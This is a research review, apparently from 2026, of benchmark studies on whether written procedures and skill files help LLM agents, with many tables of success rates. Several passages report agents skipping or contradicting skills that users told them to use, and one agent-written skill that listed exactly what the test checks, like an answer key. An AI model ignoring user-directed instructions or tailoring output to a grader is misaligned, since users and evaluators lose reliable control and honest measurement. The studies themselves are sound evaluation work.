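The researchers also compared their hand-written rules with rules that GPT-4 wrote. The source hardly mattered in the household game, where the 13b model scored 52.2% with the hand-written rules and 51.5% with GPT-4's, a difference of one task. On HotpotQA, the F1 score was 39.3 with the hand-written rules and 25.7 with GPT-4's. GPT-4's search rules were more concise and allowed fewer repeated actions, which seems to have hurt performance on questions that needed many steps.

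As a baseline, Zhu and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-4 on the unseen ALFWorld tasks, and it completed 52 of them (38.8%). Ye and colleagues reported 113 completed tasks for nominally the same agent and model.

### What newer models do without a procedure

That difference of 61 tasks is larger than the gap between SOP-Agent and AutoGPT, and it isn't unusual. For GPT-4o, *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reports an ALFWorld success rate of 80.6% with ReAct, while *SAPO* (2026) reports 48.0% for prompting alone. For the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, ReAct scored 33.0% on 109 unseen tasks in *ACCORD* (2026) and 14.9% in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026).

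*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) gives the same scores as *SAPO* for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.3% for the latter), with identical figures for all six task types. The two tables very probably come from a single measurement, so the repetition makes the scores look better established than they are.

Part of the variation comes from the game's command language. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both models kept issuing commands in a form ALFWorld didn't recognise. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, the open model Gemma-4-26B completed 23 of the 24 simple placing tasks with ReAct but none of the cleaning, heating, cooling or desk-lamp tasks, even with five attempts. Since the model could find and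 carry objects, it probably failed the other tasks because it lacked the game's commands for using things like a microwave, not because it lacked general knowledge of what they are for.

The number of attempts also affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), a ReAct agent completed all 134 tasks when it could keep trying.

With those caveats, all but the smallest prompted models usually complete about half to four-fifths of the tasks without a procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 76.1% in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, with at most 30 actions per game. In the study of graph-informed planning, the large open model Qwen3-235B completed 61% with ReAct and 97% with the study's own planning method. Small models can also do well after training on the game itself. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning* reports 91.4% for a model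 with 1.5 billion parameters.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so we can't infer from their scores how much of ALFWorld the strongest models would solve unaided. The scores also show why we can't compare a success rate with a procedure in one paper to a success rate without one in another.

HotpotQA is less informative about newer models because researchers now often use it, along with other question sets, to train small search agents. Those results measure the training method rather than the value of written steps. In *UniOPSD* (2026), for example, the trained 7-billion-parameter model came second among the methods compared on HotpotQA and first on three other question sets.

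### Household tasks with and without skills

In *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues ran something close to the control that Ye and colleagues left out. They tested four newer models with and without written skills, which they supplied as text in the prompt. For each task, a stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, ranked the skills in a shared library, and the agent received the selected ones. They don't say who wrote the skills, so the experiment tests written procedures but not necessarily human-written ones.

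Besides ALFWorld, the tests used ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out elementary science experiments, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates without and with skills, in that order.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% → 66.4% | 19.0% → 42.2% | 14.0% → 13.5% |
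| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% → 78.4% | 45.0% → 57.8% | 20.0% → 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.7% → 90.3% | 40.8% → 58.3% | 19.6% → 23.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.4% → 90.3% | 48.8% → 50.7% | 22.0% → 28.0% |

The ALFWorld gains are too large to be explained by chance. Even Kimi-K2.5, the best of the four models without skills, went from 105 tasks to 121 with them, a gain of more than two and a half standard errors by the formula above. Gemma-4-31B gained 37 tasks and Qwen3.5-9B gained 68.

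Heating accounts for much of the improvement. Without skills, Gemma-4-31B completed none of the heating tasks, the two Qwen models completed one each, and Kimi-K2.5 completed seven of 23. With skills, each of the four completed between 57% and 78% of them. This fits the earlier evidence that models lack knowledge of ALFWorld's conventions more than common sense about kitchens, and a procedure can state a convention in one line.

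Skills had mixed effects on the 18 desk-lamp tasks. Kimi-K2.5 completed all of them with or without skills, and Gemma-4-31B rose from 12 to 14, but Qwen3.5-27B fell from 15 to 11. Qwen3.5-27B also fell from 14 to 12 on the 17 tasks with two objects. The other three models improved or held steady on both types, which are also the two on which SOP-Agent did worst without examples. The drop of four tasks in one model may be chance, but it is not visible in the total, which rose by 26.

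The limit on game length probably enlarged the gains from skills. Gemma-4-31B averaged exactly 30 steps on the heating tasks it never completed, which suggests that the harness stopped every game at 30. Skills shortened the average ALFWorld game for all four models. Kimi-K2.5's average, for example, fell from about 17 steps to 13. An agent that searches more efficiently is more likely to finish within the limit, and some of the slower agents might have finished with more steps.

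Gains were smaller in the other two environments. In WebShop, the largest gain was six percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse with skills. In ScienceWorld, Kimi-K2.5 gained a little overall, but the effect varied widely by task. Its score rose from 77.5% to 95% on classification tasks, but fell from 36% to 22% on tasks such as melting and boiling, and from 70% to 55% on measurement.

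### Tasks on websites

Web navigation also requires both general skill and familiarity with each site's conventions. An agent may have learned what a sales report is but not which menu in a particular shop's software produces one.

The largest gain on web tasks comes from skills distilled by software rather than hand-written ones. In *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026), an agent solved 156 of the 258 WebArena-Hard tasks (60.5%) without skills and 210 (81.4%) with them. The median number of tool calls fell from 24 to 16. One skill lists the steps for building a report: set the date range, group the results by month, keep only completed orders, then read the table. A staff member could have written these steps, but the experiment didn't test a hand-written version.

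*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) covers 165 tasks on websites that include a shop's management pages, a map and a forum. Adding written guidance to the agent's prompt produced a net gain of six tasks, the same as SOP-Agent's gain over ReAct in ALFWorld. Individual results are available here, and they show that 34 tasks changed outcome. The agent solved 20 only with the guidance and 14 only without it. We would expect a gap of about √34, or 5.8, by chance alone, so the net gain is weak evidence that the guidance raised the success rate.

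The guidance clearly affected how the agent worked, however. On the 20 tasks that the agent solved only with guidance, its average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, and the number of runs that hit the 25-action limit fell from seven to one. For example, it went straight to the correct best-seller report and kept the right mode of travel on each leg of a route. On the tasks that it solved only without guidance, the guided agent sometimes went wrong just as quickly. It followed an incomplete hint about nearby places, opened an irrelevant page about access tokens, and in one case set the dates for a report without running it.

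## Which tasks and models gain most, and does it matter who writes the procedure?

In the broadest test on professional tasks so far, skill files that people selected and reviewed raised the average success rate from about 34% to 51%. Nearly half of the total gain came from ten of the 87 tasks. Who writes a procedure seems to matter less than whether the author can test it. Models gained almost nothing from skills they wrote in a single attempt, but skills that models revised after trial runs roughly matched the human ones.

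### A paired comparison on 87 tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, hydrology and software repair. Each task has an instruction, data, at least one skill, and a script that checks the result. The researchers estimate that a human specialist would need under an hour for six of the tasks, one to four hours for 53, and longer for 28.

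Contributors took the skills from public repositories or their own experience, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. The researchers checked the task instructions, but not the skills, for machine-written text, so a model may have partly written some of these "curated" skills.

The study tested 18 configurations, each a model paired with a harness. Every configuration attempted every task three times with the skills available and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice and open them itself. With the skills available, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 configurations improved.

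Ordinary users will probably see smaller gains than those measured on the benchmark, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the researchers chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

### Which models gained most

A gain of 20 points means something different for an agent that starts at 20% than for one that starts at 70%. Li and colleagues therefore also report normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

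g = (p_with − p_without) / (1 − p_without).

GPT-5.5 in Codex has a normalized gain of (0.665 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.197 / 0.532, or 37%. Grok 4.3 gained almost as many points, but it had more room to improve, so its normalized gain is only 24%.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalized gain | Runs that opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% | 76% |
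| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% | 90% |
| MiniMax M3, OpenHands | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 | 33.2% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenHands | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 | 31.8% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenHands | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 | 31.0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% | 54% |
| Grok 4.3, OpenHands | 22.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 | 24.4% | 85% |
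| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenHands | 27.5% | 44.7% | 17.2 | 23.7% | 64% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands | 33.5% | 47.2% | 13.6 | 20.5% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, OpenHands | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 | 16.4% | 62% |
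| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 15.5% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 | 12.1% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% | 46% |

A model's score without skills is a poor predictor of how much it gains from them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, improved by an amount that could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.8 also gained little, despite having one of the best unaided scores. Models with unaided scores in the middle of the range gained most. In the same harness, Kimi K2.6 with skills did slightly better than GPT-5.5 without them.

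The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18 points in Claude Code and 11 in OpenHands, even though it opened the skills a little less often in Claude Code.

Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the skill file may explain much of the difference in its scores between harnesses. In OpenHands, it opened a skill in only 54% of runs and passed 69% of those. The totals imply that it passed about 34% of the other runs, almost exactly its score without skills. The model chose when to open a skill, so the two groups of runs may differ in difficulty, but the results are consistent with unopened skills having no effect.

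### Which fields gained most

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
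| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with practices that training data covers poorly. That would explain why software engineering and mathematics, which are common in training data, gain least. But they didn't measure what the training data covers.

Skills don't seem to help most in the fields where the models knew least. Natural science had the largest gain but the second-highest score without skills, while finance had the lowest unaided score and a below-average gain. Across the eight fields, the correlation between unaided score and gain is only about −0.15. Unaided scores are a rough measure of what the models already knew, though, because they also depend on how hard the tasks are.

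Gains also varied widely within fields, which the field averages don't show. One software task, about cache behaviour in language-model systems, went from 1.9% to 94.4% and accounts for half of its field's gain. In cybersecurity, two tasks together gained more than the field's total, so the other five must have lost slightly on average. Across the whole benchmark, the ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average, and the other 77 by about 10.

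Those ten tasks tend to depend on one particular method or format. In one of them, the agent has to use river data to identify which measuring stations face a flood risk. Without the skill, agents improvised their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the skill, which named the log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard choice, and showed how to fit it.

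That method is public and well documented, so it was probably in the models' training data. The models may have learned the method but failed to identify it as the right one for this task. The training-data explanation is therefore plausible but too narrow, because a skill can also help by specifying which of several learned methods to use. Asking each model to describe the standard method without the skill would test this directly. If a model can describe it, poor training coverage doesn't explain its weaker results without the skill.

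### Tasks that lost, and the length of skills

Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills, but the losses were small. The largest was 7.4 points, a difference of four runs, as each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without. That could easily be chance, although an average over 18 configurations can hide a larger loss for one model.

The records of these runs suggest some ways in which a skill can do harm:

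- **Too much machinery.** In a cruise-control task, the skill pointed agents to a heavy optimization method when a simpler one would have done.
- **A worse strategy than the agent's own.** In an exam-scheduling task, a generic recipe displaced direct coding that worked better.
- **Tools the agent can't debug.** In a task using the network-monitoring program Suricata, agents failed before they had a correct file to submit.

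Li and colleagues recommend that authors state when a skill doesn't apply and include a lighter alternative.

Longer skills seemed to help less. Tasks whose skills were in the shortest quarter gained 19.0 points, and those in the next quarter gained 21.5. The gain fell to 14.5 points for longer skills and 0.7 for the longest, a group of only five tasks. Similarly, tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. These figures compare different tasks, not long and short versions of the same skill. Harder tasks may need longer instructions, so the figures don't show that shortening a skill would improve it.

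### Expert routines for investigating a break-in

A procedure can also help an agent that knows each step but stops too soon. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents security alerts and copies of disks from ten computers that the researchers had broken into. The agents had to work out what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage. Fewer than half of the attackers' actions triggered an alert, and agents tended to follow the alerts without searching the rest of the disk. Their plans often removed a malicious program but left the stolen passwords unchanged.

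The researchers then gave the models skills drawn from the routines of a professional incident-response team. These skills describe how to search a computer and organise repairs, but contain no answers for the ten cases. On a case in which attackers guessed a weak password and installed cryptocurrency-mining software, GPT-5.4's score for its repair plan rose from 26% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.7's score for finding the hidden mechanisms that let attackers return rose from 68% to 88%.

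Three language models graded the reports, and their scores closely matched a human expert's on a sample. But the skills also include templates for the report and the repair plan, and the grading rewards completeness, so some of the improvement may come from a fuller write-up rather than a better investigation.

A checklist can make an agent more thorough, but GLM-5.1 got worse at detection on two of the cases, by 12 and 11 points. Wang and colleagues think it probably worked through the categories in the skill and then stopped, missing traces that fit none of them.

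### Task networks written by people and by a model

A hierarchical task network is a way to store a procedure that comes from 1970s research on automated planning. It breaks a goal into ordered subtasks, and breaks those down further until each is small enough to carry out. For a travel booking, the top-level task might split into taking notes on the request, choosing an outbound flight, choosing a return flight and choosing a hotel. Choosing a flight in turn requires learning how the flight-search tool works.

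Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, built an agent that receives one subtask at a time. When the agent reports that it has finished, a language model checks the result before the program moves on. Splitting up the work helps if

P(κ₁) × P(κ₂) × … × P(κₙ) > P(whole task),

where each κ is a subtask and P is the chance of completing it. The gain per subtask has to be large, because the chances multiply. Four subtasks with a 90% chance each give only a 66% chance of finishing all four.

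They tried the agent on four kinds of problem, with these results for hand-written networks:

- **Travel booking (43 requests).** GPT-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters, never completed even the first flight without the network. With it, the model chose a correct outbound flight in 81% of requests, both flights in 60%, and both flights and the hotel in 40%. Nemotron, with 70 billion parameters, completed all three bookings in 12% of requests with the network and in none without it.
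- **Recipes (20 requests).** The agent had to find a dish that uses only the ingredients it was given. The network raised GPT-oss-120b from 0% to 25% and Nemotron from 50% to 80%.
- **Blocks World.** The agent had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. As the number of blocks rose from three to nine, GPT-oss-120b still solved about 70% of problems with the network, against less than 5% without it. GPT-oss-20b with the network did much better than the 120-billion model without it.
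- **Unit movement.** The agent had to move groups of units across a map to surround a target. On one of the problem sizes, the 20-billion model with the network again beat the larger model without it.

A small model with a procedure can therefore beat a much larger one without it. The recipe result is weaker evidence for this, because Nemotron was already far ahead of GPT-oss-120b when neither had a network.

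The comparison also exaggerates what the networks add, because the baseline had an unusual weakness. The agent could see only the result of its latest action, so it had to copy anything important into a notes file. GPT-oss-120b often failed to do this and kept rereading the request and the rules until it ran out of moves. The hand-written networks tell the agent to take notes. Hsiao and colleagues reduced the problem in Blocks World without a network by adding the notes to the stated goal.

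Hsiao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write networks for Blocks World and unit movement. These worked better than no network, but the results were mixed compared with the hand-written versions. Hsiao and colleagues found Gemini's networks less specific, and the texts support this. For unit movement, the human network tells the agent to divide the units into three groups and then move each group in turn. Gemini's tells it to "plan strategy" and then write down the actions, which leaves the hard part to the agent.

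In Blocks World, the human-written network starts by putting every block on the table, which takes extra steps but is hard to get wrong. Gemini's network saves steps by moving only the misplaced blocks, but the agent must then judge which blocks are misplaced.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. In one session, the agent studied a task and wrote a skill for it, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with that skill.

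| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they had with no skills. The researchers read some of the runs with the most extreme differences to find out why.

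In Codex and Gemini CLI, ten of the twelve runs examined contained no sign that the agent had noticed the generated skill. In Claude Code, the session for writing the skill and the session for doing the task shared one run, so writing the skill could use up the time for the task. On one 3D-conversion task, the first session produced a correct file but put it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and it was still writing the skill when the run ended.

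Some skills stated mistakes as fact. One said that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert it, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against this assumption. The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so it isn't a clear-cut error. The best result for a self-written skill was on a web-page repair task, but that skill was closer to an answer key than a procedure because it listed the exact components that the test would check.

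These findings don't fully explain the 11-point drop, because a skill that the agent never opens should leave its score roughly unchanged. Some runs are missing from this condition, but counting them all as failures would explain at most about three points of the drop.

Other results suggest that self-written skills have an effect near zero. Jiang and colleagues cite the first version of SkillsBench, in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retested 83 of the tasks with the newer GPT-6 Luna, which scored 45.5% with no skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote in one pass, and 48.0% with skills it wrote using Anthropic's skill-writing guide. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), self-created skills helped, though less than human ones. So there is good evidence that untested self-written skills can't replace curated ones, but much weaker evidence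 that they lower scores.

### Procedures learned from results

Models write better procedures when they can learn from earlier runs. Human-written procedures can also help. In an early comparison on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites modeled on real ones, *SteP* (2023) gave GPT-4 a library of 14 hand-written workflows, such as how to search a site's listings. The agent completed 33% of the tasks, compared with 15% for earlier agents. With the same instructions in one long prompt, it completed 23%, so much of the gain came from showing it only the relevant part.

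In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the procedures instead of a human. After each task, the model judged whether the run had succeeded. If it had, the model extracted a reusable routine, replaced specific details with placeholders such as "{product-name}", and added the routine to the prompt for later tasks. This agent completed 35.5% of tasks, slightly more than the agent with human-written workflows.

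The learned workflows, which needed no human author, did about as well overall as the human ones. The difference is only about one standard error, and the agents ran in different harnesses. When the researchers kept just one task from each template, so that the agent couldn't benefit from near-copies, the scores were 33.2% and 32.1%, a gap of about two tasks. On the full set, the human workflows did better on the shopping site (37% against 31%) and the discussion forum (59% against 51%), while the learned ones did better on maps (43% against 30%) and the site-management pages (29% against 24%).

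Newer systems also revise skills that fail. *SkillEvolver* (2026) has a model write a skill, try it and rewrite it. In the paper's own tests, the rewritten skills beat the curated ones by more than ten points after two rounds. But when Tao and colleagues ran the method with GPT-6 Luna, it scored 54.5%, slightly below the 56.4% for curated skills.

Their own system, Skill∞, scored 60.7%. It examines records of failed runs, proposes changes, tests them and submits each new version to an independent reviewer. It also improves the instructions it follows when revising skills. Without that feature, it scored 55.9%, about the same as with curated skills.

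These comparisons don't isolate the effect of who wrote the skills, because the machine-written skills went through trial runs on practice tasks for the benchmark, while the human contributors wrote theirs independently of the benchmark. A person who could watch the same failures and revise the text might do as well or better, but neither study tested this.

The results on individual tasks are also closer than the averages suggest. In its own tests, *SkillEvolver* beat the human-curated skill on 24 tasks, tied on 38 and lost on 21. The human versions usually won where the work had specialised language or conventions.

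## How often do agents skip or contradict the steps they are given?

Ye and colleagues found their clearest case of an agent ignoring its instructions in the desk-lamp task. Under their procedure, the agent should take the object it has to examine, but GPT-4 tended to take the lamp. After reading the game records, they concluded that the model sometimes acted "based on its internal knowledge" instead of the procedure.

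Vague wording is very unlikely to have caused the mistake, since the words "other than the desklamp" appear four times in the part of the procedure that leads up to taking the object. SOP-Agent's filter couldn't prevent the mistake because it doesn't check which object the model names.

Ye and colleagues don't count these mistakes, but an agent that takes the lamp always loses under this procedure, so the losses set an upper limit. SOP-Agent lost 8 of the 18 lamp games without worked examples and 4 with them, though some of those losses may have had other causes, such as running out of queries. Ye and colleagues also don't quote what the model wrote before it took the lamp, so we can't tell whether it disregarded the instruction or misunderstood which object it had to examine.

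### Five kinds of departure

There are at least five ways for a run to depart from a written procedure, and only some of them are reversion.

| Departure | Example in the lamp task | Is it reversion? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opens the procedure | It sees the name of a lamp skill and starts searching without reading it | Not strictly, because it hasn't read the steps |
| It skips a step | It walks past a closed drawer without opening it | Possibly, but it may have lost its place |
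| It contradicts a step | It takes the lamp instead of the clock | Probably, if it understood the task |
| It misapplies a step | It keeps trying to open a shelf because the procedure mentions opening closed places | No, it is following the text too literally |
| It misreads the situation | It concludes that a drawer is empty when the clock is inside | No, it could make this mistake under any instructions |

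In most of the failed customer-service runs that Ye and colleagues examined, the model took a branch that the observation ruled out, so these runs belong in the last row.

A success rate can't distinguish these cases and can even hide them, because an agent may finish the task without reading the procedure. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore measures whether the agent opens a skill separately from whether it completes the task. It repeats each trial at least ten times with identical inputs to measure how often each happens.

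### Does the agent open the procedure?

In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make slide decks, websites, posters, charts and reports. They put a relevant skill file where each agent's harness would normally look for it. Across a sample of 100 tasks per agent, the agents opened the file in about 48% of runs on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the test, opened it in about 20%.

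When the researchers added an explicit instruction to use the skill, the average rose to 94%. The agents also opened the file earlier, after an average of 3.3 steps instead of 4.4. Claude Opus 4.6 still lagged behind several other models. It opened the skill in over 95% of presentation tasks but in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks.

That choice may have been sensible. All six presentation skills improved the visual design of the slides, while skills for charts and reports raised the overall score by less than 0.04 on a five-point scale. If a skill is only advice, an agent loses little by not opening a weak one. But here the user had told the agent to use the skill, and if the procedure had been binding, the agent's opinion of its value would not have justified skipping it.

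Agents open fewer skills as more are installed. Liu, Chen and Zhang (*Lost in Implicit Routing*, 2026) tested this on 82 tasks from SkillsBench, the set of professional tasks described earlier. They kept each task's own skills installed and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. They ran three open models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, three times on every task.

With no added skills, the agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills, and 9.3% of runs opened none. With 1,000 added skills, they opened 27.4% of the relevant ones, and 51.6% of runs opened none. The agents rarely opened a wrong skill instead, and most worked without one.

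The models could still recognise most of the relevant skills. When Liu and colleagues asked them to choose skills from the full list without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. GLM-5 had the widest gap between choosing skills and using them. It chose 82.5% of the relevant skills when asked to choose, but opened only 20.9% while working.

The meaning of the irrelevant skills' descriptions seems to cause most of the drop, not the longer prompt. In a smaller test on ten tasks, the researchers replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. The share of relevant skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Hiding only the descriptions worked nearly as well.

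Telling the agent to start by planning its use of skills helped less, raising the share to 44.6%. In one of those runs, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, covering the control method, vehicle motion and performance measures. It loaded only the first, and the run failed.

Success rates fell much less than the use of skills. The share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. On a subset of 37 tasks, the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, so a company that tracked only finished tasks would barely notice the change.

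### Why the studies disagree about opening

Li and colleagues concluded from SkillsBench that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck, and that the remaining failures often come after the agent has opened it. Their result differs from that of Liu and colleagues mainly because of the size of the skill library. In SkillsBench, an agent sees only the skills for its task. The agents tested by Liu and colleagues opened most of the skills under the same condition.

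The low rate in OpenSkillEval may have to do with the kind of task. Library size doesn't explain it, because the relevant skill was easy to find. SkillsBench reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, whereas current models can make a passable slide deck without a skill. An agent may not open a skill because it expects to be able to do the task without it.

The same system may also read its skills more often in some fields than in others. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), agents read the workflow skills in nearly every run of one benchmark. On a second benchmark, they read them less consistently in investment banking and law than in management consulting.

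### How much do agents follow after opening the file?

Ying and colleagues also examined whether agents followed a skill after opening it. For skills with explicit steps, a judge model split the text into steps and compared them with the record of the run. Agents skipped some steps and contradicted others, even when the user had told them to use the skill. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models under test.

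Han and colleagues measured this in more detail in SKILL-USE, with 79 public skills, 177 tasks, eight models and two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Three measures cover different parts of the agent's behaviour:

- **Trigger** (*g*) is 1 if the agent opens the skill and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Compliance** (*C*) is the weighted share of the skill's requirements that the agent meets.
- **Boundary** (*B*) is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the agent respects.

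The combined score is

SU = *g* × (0.7*C* + 0.3*B*).

Suppose an agent opens the skill, meets three of five equally weighted requirements and obeys one of two prohibitions. Its score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. An agent that does the same things without opening the skill scores zero.

In the table, CC stands for Claude Code, and compliance covers only runs that opened the skill.

| Model | Opened, CC | Opened, Codex | Compliance, CC | Compliance, Codex | Combined score, CC | Combined score, Codex |
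|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 97% | 0.625 | 0.490 | 0.613 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 84% | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.599 | 0.535 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 88% | 0.638 | 0.626 | 0.597 | 0.559 |
| MiniMax M3 | 83% | 86% | 0.592 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 68% | 0.590 | 0.304 | 0.318 | 0.238 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 71% | 0.638 | 0.599 | 0.267 | 0.421 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 65% | 0.588 | 0.571 | 0.250 | 0.379 |
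| Kimi K2.6 | 34% | 71% | 0.576 | 0.529 | 0.190 | 0.374 |

The best combined score was 0.613. The best compliance after opening the file was 0.638, so even the most compliant agents missed more than a third of the weighted requirements in a document they had opened.

The Claude Code scores for Qwen3.6-Max, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are probably too high. Han and colleagues give lower figures elsewhere in the paper (0.262, 0.202 and 0.195), and these fit the rest of the table better, because a model that opens the skill in a third of runs scores zero in the rest.

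Agents mostly did better on prohibitions than on requirements. After opening the skill in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 respected 72% of the weighted prohibitions and met 63% of the weighted requirements. An agent that breaks a prohibition plainly contradicts the text, while one that misses a requirement may have skipped the step or done something else instead.

Compliance also varied by type of skill. It was highest for work on files, databases and data science, where a skill typically names a tool or a format, and lower for business analysis and software architecture, where the steps involve open-ended planning. Security was the only category in which agents followed the required steps reasonably well but often broke the prohibitions.

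The same model can comply at different rates in different harnesses. GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs in both Claude Code and Codex, yet its compliance was 0.625 in Claude Code and 0.490 in Codex. Part of this gap may come from the turn limits, which were 120 in Claude Code and 80 in Codex.

### Which missed steps point to habit?

An ordinary compliance score counts both steps that are particular to the procedure and steps that a competent model would take anyway, like testing a program before handing it over. An agent that never read the procedure could score well on the steps it would take anyway, so its score on them is little evidence of whether it follows instructions.

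Han and colleagues tried to remove the first kind with a masked check, in which they hid the skill and asked whether a strong model would take the step from the task description and general good practice alone. If so, they stopped scoring the step. For example, a skill might require a web service to limit requests per user rather than per internet address. The score can include that exact choice but not the general idea of limiting requests. Reviewers from at least two model families then had to agree that each remaining step was hard to arrive at without the skill.

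This check makes the results relevant to reversion, because the scored steps ask for something the model wouldn't normally do. When an agent opens the skill and then misses such a step, it behaves as we would expect if it had fallen back on its usual way of working.

But it isn't proof of reversion. The agent may have run out of turns, lost its place in the text or wrongly decided that a condition didn't apply. Scores for single runs are also noisy. When the same judge model scored 83 runs three times, a run's compliance score typically varied by about 0.12. To show reversion directly, we would need to see the agent do the same thing with the procedure in view as it does without the procedure.

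The check also let some easier steps through. We can work this out from the published averages, because average compliance over all runs is a mixture of runs that opened the skill and runs that didn't. If *t* is the share of runs that opened it, then

C_unopened = (C_all − *t* × C_opened) / (1 − *t*).

For DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code, this gives (0.439 − 0.324 × 0.588) / 0.676, or about 0.37. The other three models that usually did not open the file in Claude Code were at 0.37 to 0.38. These agents met more than a third of the requirements without reading them, compared with roughly 60% when they had opened the file. So opening the file seems to have raised compliance by only about 20 to 27 percentage points. But the models chose when to open it, so the two groups of runs may have involved different tasks.

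The same calculation suggests that opening the skill had even less effect on whether the four models respected its prohibitions. They respected about 60% to 64% of them without opening the skill, and between 46% and 70% after opening it.

### Preloading the text

One possible remedy for agents that often fail to open a procedure is to put its full text in the prompt. Han and colleagues tested this in Codex by running each model on each task twice, once with the skill available on demand and once with it preloaded.

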